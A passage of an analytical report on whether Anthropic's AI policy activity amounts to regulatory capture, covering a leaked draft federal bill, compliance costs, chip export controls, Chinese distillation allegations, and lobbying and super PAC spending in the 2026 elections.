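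The draft would require independent evaluators to assess developers' models and safety practices. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to it. The developer could pay the evaluator, provided the fee didn't depend on the result. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that evaluators could certify themselves, with no licence and no standards to meet. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." Banning fees tied to results does little to prevent this, because a developer can still replace an evaluator it finds too strict.

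To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order and present its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had found. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, to users and to the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry," noticed that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

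The evaluator and court clauses make each other worse. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), Mowshowitz observes that the evaluator a developer picks would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. If that evaluator were lenient, the Commerce Department would have little evidence to bring to court, and the judge would not have to give the department's opinion any special weight.

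The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including the central parts of SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It would not override laws on child safety and civil rights. It would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and would bar federal agencies and officials other than Commerce from suspending one. Calvin concluded that the bill would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a dangerous model.

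### How it compares with the FRONTIER Act

According to Hashim, Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act treat most state laws similarly, and both would require third-party evaluators. The FRONTIER Act also sets standards and licensing requirements for evaluators, which Anthropic's draft does not, but it lacks the draft's clause against state suspensions.

Hashim also objects that Anthropic's draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. With the state laws gone, only another act of Congress could strengthen the rules. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's complaint in June that AI improves enormously in the years Congress takes to act. Anthropic had itself asked California for a regulator with the power to update SB 53.

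Hashim credited the draft with some improvements on the FRONTIER Act. He said it had good provisions on security at AI companies, and that it dealt with models that escape containment and with AI that automates AI research. He still thought the draft was much weaker overall, and found the timing inexcusable because the summer's incidents had made Congress more willing to act than it was when Obernolte and Trahan wrote their bill.

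Some critics wanted a better version from Anthropic. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, called the draft a "bad joke" and objected to the company writing its own laws at all, an objection that would apply equally to a strong bill.

### Anthropic's replies

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within days in a statement that Mowshowitz reprints. He said that the draft turned the ideas in the Advanced AI Framework into legislative language, that Anthropic had shared it with a few congressional offices, and that it did not include everything the company wanted. The ideas about pacing were too new to include.

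Cimino said Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should preempt state safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. He conceded that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. The draft already preserved whistleblower laws and liability under state common law. He added that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI bill that doesn't limit regulation somewhere. That is probably true, and the FRONTIER Act contains much the same bargain. This reluctance explains why Anthropic would offer preemption, but it doesn't explain why the company asked for so little in return.

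Cimino compared the court procedure to existing emergency powers for workplace and chemical hazards. The comparison is partly fair, since workplace safety officials must also ask a federal court to stop an imminent danger. Mowshowitz replied that in those cases a judge can issue a temporary order before hearing the employer, so in practice the danger stops before the case is argued. He also thought frontier AI should face a tougher procedure than a factory, because some of its possible mistakes would be permanent. Cimino agreed that the standard must not be so high that the government never uses the power. He said the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers intact, which seems to conflict with a clause barring everyone but Commerce from suspending a model.

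He defended the thresholds as California's own, while allowing that it was probably time to reconsider them.

Amodei said he had not read the text of the draft. If that is true, the draft is poor evidence of his personal intentions, but his not having read it does little to defend the company. He had argued since June that the government should be able to block dangerous models, and his own staff were showing Congress this bill as a way to give the government that power.

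The November essay gives a fairer idea of what Amodei wants than the leaked draft does. Both the essay and the June proposal that the draft supposedly translated differ from the draft on nearly every disputed point.

| | June 2026 proposal | Leaked draft | November 2026 essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | A government agency, or private bodies it authorises and inspects | Evaluators who certify themselves | Government agencies, or bodies they license |
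| Who can block a model | The government, in light of outside tests | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it | The government, through a defined administrative process |
| When | Unacceptable risk in four areas | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from three causes | Unacceptable risk to the public |
| State laws | States keep an important role, by Cimino's account | Overridden on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | States free to go further in most areas |

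In the November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Six weeks after attacking the draft, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed with both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

A less flattering possible explanation for the change is that Anthropic asked each time for whatever it thought Congress would accept. The Democrats did well in the November elections, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, expected power in Washington to shift soon as calls for restrictions on AI grew. But Cimino had promised revisions before the elections, so they can't explain the whole change.

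### Which form of capture the draft fits

The draft doesn't fit Sacks's charge. Evaluators without licences and a regulator that must persuade a judge are almost the opposite of a permissioning regime, and would be a poor way to keep newcomers out of the market.

The draft fits corrosive capture much better. It would have replaced state rules, including Illinois's audit requirement, with a federal system in which the audit market was undemanding and the government could rarely act. Federal banking agencies similarly displaced state mortgage laws. Every frontier developer would have benefited, which is also typical of corrosive capture. Hashim thought the company had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns.

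Several facts count against that reading. The draft would have created real duties, and in one respect it went beyond Illinois's rules, under which auditors check only whether a company followed its own plan. Its preemption, which caused much of the anger, was mostly no broader than the FRONTIER Act's. Anthropic also had a reason besides profit to want a judge involved, because the Commerce Department had forced it to withdraw two of its models in June 2026. Mowshowitz and Hashim both saw fear of the government as a motive for the draft. That motive is self-interested, but the public also benefits when officials can't shut down a company for political reasons. But a fair court procedure could have provided that protection without telling the judge to weigh only the harms of blocking a model.

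Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, the draft is at most an attempt at capture, because Congress had not enacted it and Anthropic had agreed to rewrite part of it. It is still evidence of what the company was willing to accept when it expected little scrutiny. The November essay is much better policy, but it commits Anthropic to very little, so the next bill text the company gives Congress will be a better test.

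## Who would bear the cost of the rules Anthropic backed

Sacks's charge depends on the rules burdening Anthropic's rivals more than they burden Anthropic. State safety laws mostly require developers to spend staff time and pay auditors, and nearly all the developers they cover are very large. Export controls and the campaign against distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) can deprive a competitor of chips or training data. These measures burden rivals much more, and most of the rivals affected are Chinese.

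### Why a fixed cost favours large firms

Writing a safety framework, hiring an auditor and keeping staff ready to report incidents cost roughly the same whether a developer has one million customers or a hundred million. Lawmakers often exempt companies below a threshold, which protects the smallest, but the burden relative to size is then heaviest for companies just above the threshold.

SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Suppose, for illustration, that a law like it costs each of these developers $10 million a year.

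| Developer | Revenue | Illustrative cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in 2024 | $386 million | None, because it is below the threshold (2.6% without the exemption) |
| A company at the threshold | $500 million | 2% |
| Anthropic in the first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | 0.06% |

Relative to revenue, the company at the threshold bears more than 30 times Anthropic's burden. The real gap would be wider, because the last row overstates Anthropic's burden by comparing a full year's cost with half a year's revenue. This is the advantage critics of safety laws have in mind, and it exists regardless of what Anthropic intended.

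The advantage is probably small. Ten million dollars would pay 40 people $250,000 each, which seems high for a law that mainly requires documents. If the true figure were $1 million, a company at the threshold would pay 0.2 percent of its revenue. Under SB 1047, a $100 million training run was the mark of a frontier model, and a company that can afford one can usually afford the paperwork. The price of chips keeps out far more newcomers than SB 53 does.

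Anthropic's growth suggests a successful developer may not stay near the threshold for long. Its 2024 revenue would have exempted it, but by October 2025 its annualised revenue was $7 billion. A company that grew more slowly would bear the burden for years.

Illinois's yearly audits cost more than California's disclosures, and the mandatory tests Anthropic wants from Congress would cost still more. Delay could hurt a company more than the cost of audits or tests. If the government blocked a release for three months, a company with several other models on sale could wait, while a start-up with one model and little cash might not survive. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois don't give officials the power to block a release, but Anthropic has asked Congress to create it. Sacks's worry about newcomers therefore applies much more strongly to the federal proposals than to the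 state laws he was complaining about in 2025.

### The companies the laws reach

Few companies have both the computing power and the revenue to count as large frontier developers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI are the clearest candidates, though developers don't always publish how much computing power they used. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are far above the revenue threshold, so the main duties would apply to them whenever they trained a large enough model. None of these eight companies is a start-up in the ordinary sense.

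Independent developers of open-weight models often earn little from them, so the revenue test tends to exempt these developers from SB 53's heavier duties. Reflection AI, an American company that had not yet launched a public model in July 2026, may be a borderline case. If it trained a model above the computing threshold but stayed below the revenue threshold, it would have only the law's light duties for smaller developers.

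Reflection seems to have been more worried about Washington. *6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026) quotes an account of a June meeting about the administration's programme for reviewing new models, where a Reflection representative asked for exemptions for open models based on their capabilities. Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, expected officials to raise the permitted capability level more slowly for open models than for closed ones, partly because he thought the closed companies lobby far more effectively.

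State rules can also divide the large AI companies. Anthropic endorsed a Massachusetts bill that would require independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), though The Information had reported every four months. The bill would make developers publish the findings and let the attorney general sue those that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without these requirements. It can afford the tests about as easily as Anthropic can, so a fixed cost that only Anthropic could absorb doesn't easily explain the disagreement.

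### Companies that build on other people's models

Far more start-ups build products on existing models than train frontier models. The state frontier laws put the duties on the model's developer, so these start-ups would pay mainly through higher prices. If Anthropic passed on the full illustrative $10 million, its prices would rise by less than 0.1 percent. Losing access to a model would hurt these start-ups much more, which is another reason the federal power to block releases matters.

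Start-ups that use Chinese open-weight models have more to fear. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert concedes that no bill will ban open models outright, but says a vague one could expose their users to legal risk or demand paperwork that small contributors can't manage. He thinks Western academics and small companies would lose most, because building a widely used replacement for the Chinese models would take at least six months. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to those models would be a "big problem for doing research."

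### Export controls on chips

Anthropic has argued for chip controls at least as firmly as for safety laws. In December 2025 its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, testified before a Senate subcommittee. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap in AI. He thought China had the advantage in electricity and manufacturing, and formidable talent. But the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and manufacturers produced perhaps a hundred times as many of them.

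Chhabra praised the administration for refusing to allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, and urged it to block the somewhat weaker H200 too. He also wanted tighter controls on chipmaking machinery. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that by July 2026 Anthropic was citing distillation as a further reason for tougher controls.

In May 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to about half and that the restrictions had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips faster. He wanted the world's developers, including China's, to keep building on American technology. Chhabra disagreed, arguing that China's leaders would buy American chips only until their own industry could replace them.

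Both companies' policies suit their businesses. Nvidia sells chips, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who want to buy them. Lambert writes in *Interconnects* that Nvidia has another motive, because open models keep its market from shrinking to a few huge customers able to design their own chips. Huang had resigned by mid-November 2026, but Nvidia still has that interest.

The controls hurt some of Anthropic's rivals. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*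 (2026). Such a delay would be a far greater burden than a two-percent compliance cost.

American developers might also get cheaper computing. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were looking for American clients to replace Chinese demand, and that the hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip had fallen 7 percent since the end of October. The fall may have other causes, but Anthropic rents a lot of computing power and would benefit from lower prices.

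Still, Anthropic did not invent this policy. The first Trump administration pressed the Netherlands to stop China from getting the most advanced chipmaking machines, and Anthropic was founded in that administration's last month. The Biden administration introduced broad chip controls in October 2022, before Claude was on sale. Anthropic can fairly claim to have joined a national-security policy that already had support in both parties. Its lobbying may have helped keep or tighten the controls since then, and the company stood to gain commercially from that.

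### The distillation allegations

Distillation is common in AI. Developers use it to make small, cheap versions of their large models, and many start-ups and university groups train on the outputs of other companies' models. Musk admitted in court that xAI had "partly" done this with OpenAI's technology. Anthropic objects to competitors who use fake accounts and resellers to get around its terms of service and its ban on Chinese customers, then extract Claude's abilities on a huge scale.

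Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The company's evidence included IP addresses, payment patterns and account data that it matched to particular staff. It said MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release. According to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026), Anthropic told senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April.

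Anthropic's figures in September were much larger. It attributed campaigns to seven Chinese labs, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives numbers for five of them.

| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
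| MiniMax | Over 13 million | – |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days |

The periods differ, so the columns don't measure growth. Alibaba's September total also overlaps with the one in the June letter. A count of exchanges doesn't show how much they improved a Chinese model.

The American government backs the central allegation. On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the country's cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies and accused them of extracting billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) from American models since 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the claims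 "groundless and legally unsound." The agencies' support carries weight, but it may not be fully independent, because Anthropic had been sharing its technical evidence with the authorities since at least February.

### Lambert's argument that the campaign is capture

Lambert accepts that Chinese labs abuse access to American models and that companies should stop them, but he objects to their asking the government for help. He thinks Anthropic's campaign may have begun with a genuine business concern but has become "the definition of regulatory capture," because a government ban on the Chinese models would make Anthropic's products much safer commercially. He also sees a contradiction in Anthropic's position. If Claude is as powerful as Anthropic says, he argues, the company should be able to secure its own service, and a truly dangerous model shouldn't be on a public service at all.

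Lambert's view of sincerity is closer to Stigler's than to that of Carpenter and Moss, who don't count an honest mistake as capture. His claim that Anthropic is effectively asking for a ban on nearly all Chinese open models goes further than the evidence. He reasons that products built on open models need steady improvements, so cutting off the labs' progress would amount to a ban. But in February Anthropic asked for a coordinated response from industry, cloud providers and policymakers, and used distillation to argue for chip controls.

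The order of events fits the charge of capture better here than it does for the state bills. Anthropic and OpenAI made their accusations early in 2026. In April the White House issued a memo on "industrial-scale" campaigns (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026), and a House bill against AI model theft had the same theme. But by mid-October the government had not responded to distillation by putting any Chinese lab on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to a foreign firm. The government had not issued a comprehensive policy either, as Zhou noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

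Defenders of the policy argue that national security would justify it even if Anthropic made money from it. A copied model may lack the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with weapons or cyberattacks, and once a lab publishes the model's weights, nobody can recall them. Copying also weakens the chip controls. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve estimate that the United States has about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14 percent, yet Chinese models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average. Distillation could partly explain why the gap is so small. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank that doesn't sell AI models, urged Congress to act against what he called China's illicit campaign.

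Anthropic's version of this argument is difficult to refute. In February it said that much of China's rapid progress came from distillation, so people were wrong to take that progress as evidence that export controls didn't work. With this reasoning, Anthropic can credit the controls when Chinese labs fall behind and blame distillation when they keep up. Policymakers need an independent estimate of how much distillation contributes, and *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) asked them to get one before they committed to new restrictions. Lambert argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the benefit is very uneven. In his view, distillation can quickly improve an ability that a lab hasn't learned to train for itself, but most of it is fairly benign processing of data.

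Better evidence came in November, when Z.AI's next flagship model was late partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to one of The Business Times' sources. This suggests that distillation mattered to at least one Chinese lab, and it supports Lambert's view that companies can do much of the enforcement themselves. Anthropic said in October that its new safeguards left distillers with 90 to 99 percent less data to collect. The safeguards slightly inconvenienced its customers, because some had to update their software and the filters could block up to one harmless request in a thousand.

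The remedy Congress chooses will determine who else bears the burden. A penalty for using fake accounts would fall on labs that cheat. A restriction on using models that people have already downloaded would fall mainly on American researchers and start-ups, and it would protect Anthropic from cheaper competition at home. If Anthropic asked for that restriction, it would be much better evidence of capture than asking for the penalty.

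## Lobbying and election spending

Congress will decide many of the issues that matter most to Anthropic's rivals, from mandatory testing to the use of Chinese models. Anthropic lobbies federal officials on these issues, and in 2026 it also gave $40 million to an advocacy group with three linked campaign committees. Its competitors and their investors spend heavily too.

### Federal lobbying

Companies that lobby the federal government must disclose their spending every quarter. Anthropic, Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz each spent more than $1 million in a quarter for the first time in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.97 million, more than Nvidia and more than double its own spending a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia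 in Washington* (2026).

Reported spending, in millions of dollars:

| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI | Nvidia | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 | – | 8.0 |
| Q2 2025 | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| Q3 2025 | over 1 | under 1 | over 1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Q1 2026 | 1.6 | 1.0 | – | – | – |
| Q2 2026 | 1.97 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 3.57 | 5.99 |
| Q3 2026 | – | – | – | – | 5.9 |

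Anthropic outspent OpenAI on lobbying in both of the first two quarters of 2026. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) described the first quarter as a record for both companies. Google still spent nearly twice as much as Anthropic in the second quarter, and Meta spent three times as much. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) found that Meta again outspent the other big technology companies in the third quarter.

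The gap in spending on AI policy is probably narrower than the gap between these totals. In 2025 Meta also lobbied on children's safety and digital trade, and Google on online advertising (Axios, 2025). Anthropic concentrated on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Its lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department.

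Annual totals show a similar pattern. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Google's parent, Alphabet, spent $13.1 million in 2025 and Nvidia $4.9 million. Anthropic spent less in all of 2025 than the roughly $3.6 million it spent in the first half of 2026. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts combined spending by Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for the third quarter of 2026, up 23 percent from the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the separate figures in the table add up to only $4.4 million, so POGO must be counting something the table leaves out.

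Anthropic has very quickly become a substantial lobbyist, though not the biggest. Its $40 million in donations is about eleven times what it spent on lobbying in the first half of 2026, so the donations are the more important part of its political spending.

### Public First Action and its super PACs

Public First Action is a nonprofit founded by two former members of Congress, Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican. Tax law lets it advocate policies and keep its donors secret, as long as elections aren't its main activity. It is tied to three super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The lead committee is Public First. Carson runs Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats, and Stewart runs Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans.

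On February 12, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it was giving Public First Action $20 million. It said it expected the group to promote transparency rules for frontier developers, a federal framework, chip export controls, and targeted regulation of AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. The group would also oppose preemption of state laws unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards. Anthropic said that none of this was for its own benefit.

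Journalists widely assumed that the money would pay for campaign advertising. In April, Anthropic told the news site Transformer that it had barred Public First Action from using the gift to influence federal elections. Neither organization had previously disclosed the restriction, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Anthropic disclosed it only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law against political contributions by government contractors. The restriction may therefore reflect legal caution more than a principled wish to stay out of elections.

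Transformer argued that the earlier silence had helped Public First Action, because politicians and other donors believed Anthropic's wealth was behind its campaigns. Transformer suggested that the group might be a "paper tiger" without that wealth.

On July 21, Anthropic (2026) gave Public First Action another $20 million and stated that neither donation could be used to influence the election of any federal, state or local candidate. The group needed the money less by then, because it had raised over $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and only $20 million of that had come from Anthropic.

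The restriction matters less than it first appears. Educational ads can closely resemble campaign ads. Transformer describes a Public First Action advertisement that said New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call him about AI safeguards. Such an ad may count as education because it doesn't tell anyone how to vote. Also, if Anthropic pays for the group's policy work, other donors' gifts can go to elections. Political activity usually has to stay below half of the group's spending, so a larger education budget also raises the amount it can spend on campaigns.

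### What Anthropic's employees gave

Anthropic's staff gave to the super PACs directly. Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the Federal Election Commission, lists every large gift to the lead committee between April and June. Amodei gave $1 million, five other Anthropic employees gave about $2.15 million between them, and the company gave nothing. Employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI gave the remaining $255,000.

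Anthropic employees thus supplied more than 90 percent of what the committee raised in that quarter. They gave personal money, which the committee could spend on any race. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page in the campaign-finance tracker run by the writer Molly White, describes Anthropic as the network's chief funder, but that does not distinguish the company from its employees. Donations traceable to those employees also cover only a small part of the network's campaigning. Jobs and Democracy PAC, the network's biggest spender, had raised $20.7 million by the end of September. About three quarters of that came from Public First Action, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), and the public can't see who supplied that money.

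Anthropic also set up a conventional corporate PAC, AnthroPAC, in April 2026 to donate to candidates of both parties. Employees fund it voluntarily and can give at most $5,000 a year each, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

### Leading the Future

The opposing network, Leading the Future, is older and has richer individual donors. It launched in August 2025 to work against stricter AI regulation, chiefly by promoting a single federal framework that would override stronger state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* traces the network's design to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, with which it shares a strategist. Fairshake rewards friendly candidates in both parties and attacks a few opponents hard enough to frighten the rest.

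| | Public First network | Leading the Future network |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit with undisclosed donors | Public First Action | Build American AI |
| Arm for Democrats | Jobs and Democracy PAC | Think Big |
| Arm for Republicans | Defending Our Values | American Mission |
| Main aim | Stronger safeguards, and no preemption without them | One federal framework in place of state laws |
| Total the group says it raised | Over $80 million by June 2026 | Over $140 million by April 2026 |
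| Spent on federal races | $23.3 million in 14 races by late October | $37.3 million in 50 races by late November |

Leading the Future's super PACs have disclosed $80.8 million in contributions. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million between them. The rest includes $500,000 from the investor Ron Conway and $100,000 from the AI company Perplexity. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the network claims to have raised over $140 million. The larger figure may include pledges or gifts to the nonprofit.

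OpenAI isn't among these donors, and Anthropic doesn't appear in Public First's filing. Describing the contest as OpenAI against Anthropic is therefore misleading, although people who own large stakes in the two companies supplied a lot of the money. Brockman and his wife gave about eight times as much as the six Anthropic employees.

Meta set aside $65 million of its own money to elect AI-friendly state officials in 2026, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. That is more than Anthropic gave to Public First Action.

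### Alex Bores's primary

The two networks fought hardest over one House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary to succeed the retiring Jerry Nadler in the 12th District. Leading the Future made Bores its main target, and he was the only Democrat it spent significant money opposing.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that Leading the Future had already spent $1.1 million on television ads and messages attacking Bores when Public First's Jobs and Democracy PAC entered the race in February 2026 with $450,000 in his favour. Leading the Future eventually spent $8.2 million attacking him. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $15.03 million supporting him, according to Transformer's tracker, which was more than four fifths of the PAC's total election spending.

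Earlier counts were lower. For instance, NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* put Public First's spending at roughly $13 million just after the vote. Rogelberg (2026), however, gave a higher total for the race in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* than the $23.2 million that the two networks' filings support.

Bores campaigned on his AI law and promised national guardrails for the industry. He also made the attack ads a campaign issue, warning that such spending would deter other legislators, according to Newsday (2026). The attacks made Bores, a state legislator, nationally famous, which may have helped him.

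On June 23 he lost to Micah Lasher, a fellow member of the State Assembly. Lasher led 39 percent to 35 with 85 percent of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). The crowded field also included Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, and the lawyer George Conway.

Leading the Future could claim to have defeated its chief target, Bores, and its $8.2 million of attacks could have decided a race with a margin of about four points. But Bores's supporters in the Public First network spent nearly twice as much and still lost. Lasher had other advantages, including Nadler's backing. He had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores lost to another advocate of regulation. After winning, Lasher rebuffed both networks. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) found no sign that later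 candidates would avoid supporting AI safety.

### The November results

A super PAC can achieve a high success rate by giving to candidates who are going to win anyway. Fairshake, the model for Leading the Future, reported a success rate of about 92 percent in the 2026 elections. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

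The AI networks also avoided most of the close contests. A week before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races and most of the rest to primaries. Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the networks had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election. Nearly half supported Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline." Much of the remaining money went to safe seats, where a win is almost no evidence that the spending worked.

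Public First called the night "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," but its own side did not do especially well. Stan, citing a Fortune tally, reports that most of the Republicans either network supported in the closest races lost. Bores, who had received well over half of Public First's election money, had lost in June.

One of its successes shows how hard it is to credit a super PAC with a win. Defending Our Values spent roughly $250,000 supporting Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska before his primary, and he kept his seat in November. Fairshake spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent, more than fifty times as much. Even Fairshake can't show that its money decided the race, and Public First has a much weaker claim.

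The wider results also make it hard to isolate the effect of AI money. Democrats won control of Congress, so Republicans in close races were likely to struggle whoever paid for their ads. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes some Democratic victories partly to anger about data centres, which have little to do with the catastrophic risks in Anthropic's policy papers. Altman had said in October, referring to the industry as a whole, that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working, and the record of both networks supports his claim.

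Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election. It might still influence legislators who don't want to be its next target, even if they noticed that its attacks had an uncertain effect on Bores. Election results would not show this kind of deterrence.

### Buying rules or answering rivals

Some critics think Anthropic is paying for rules that would help it. Earle (2026) reported in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that some members of Congress suspected a disguised power grab. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, told Earle that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors." Public First Action's priorities closely match Anthropic's. They include the chip controls, which burden some of Anthropic's competitors far more than the state safety laws do.

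Anthropic's explanation in February was that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing AI safeguards, while few organisations worked on the other side. The dates support this. Andreessen and Horowitz first gave to Leading the Future in August 2025, and the Brockmans gave in September. Public First launched months later, and Anthropic first donated about half a year after Leading the Future began. The attacks also came before the support in Bores's race.

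Leading the Future could reply that the safety movement started the fight and that its own investors were also responding. When it launched, New York's legislature had just passed the RAISE Act, and the Senate had rejected the moratorium on state AI laws. On that account, Anthropic's spending could be a response to Leading the Future but not purely defensive, because it would also protect state laws that the company had endorsed or helped to shape.

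Judging by the sums, Anthropic's stated aim of offsetting its opponents' money explains its first gift better than its second. The $20 million it gave in February was far less than the $125 million that Leading the Future said it had raised. By July, Public First Action had raised about as much as Leading the Future's super PACs had disclosed, and its allies had heavily outspent those super PACs in Manhattan. When Anthropic announced the second gift, it argued that AI was advancing fast and that governments should adopt measures like those in its Advanced AI Framework, and it did not mention the opposition's money. By then it was funding a campaign for its own policies as well as offsetting its opponents' money.

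Even so, Anthropic was not the dominant spender, and more of the disclosed election money came from opponents of strict rules. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation," since Anthropic had spent more on lobbying than OpenAI. Unlike the producers in Stigler's theory, each network faced a wealthy, organised opponent, which makes it harder for either to capture Congress unnoticed.

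Public First's choice of candidate also suggests that it does not simply do what Anthropic wants. Anthropic had been lukewarm about the RAISE Act, but the network spent far more on the bill's co-author than on anyone else. He would have been a useful ally for Anthropic in Congress on some issues, but he probably would not have done whatever the company asked.

Election filings can show who paid for a campaign, but not what the donor received in return. To establish that, a critic would need to find a bill that changed in Anthropic's favour after a legislator benefited from the money. A critic is least likely to find one in Bores's case, because he helped write the RAISE Act before the network existed and then lost his race for Congress.

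## How the Trump administration treated Anthropic

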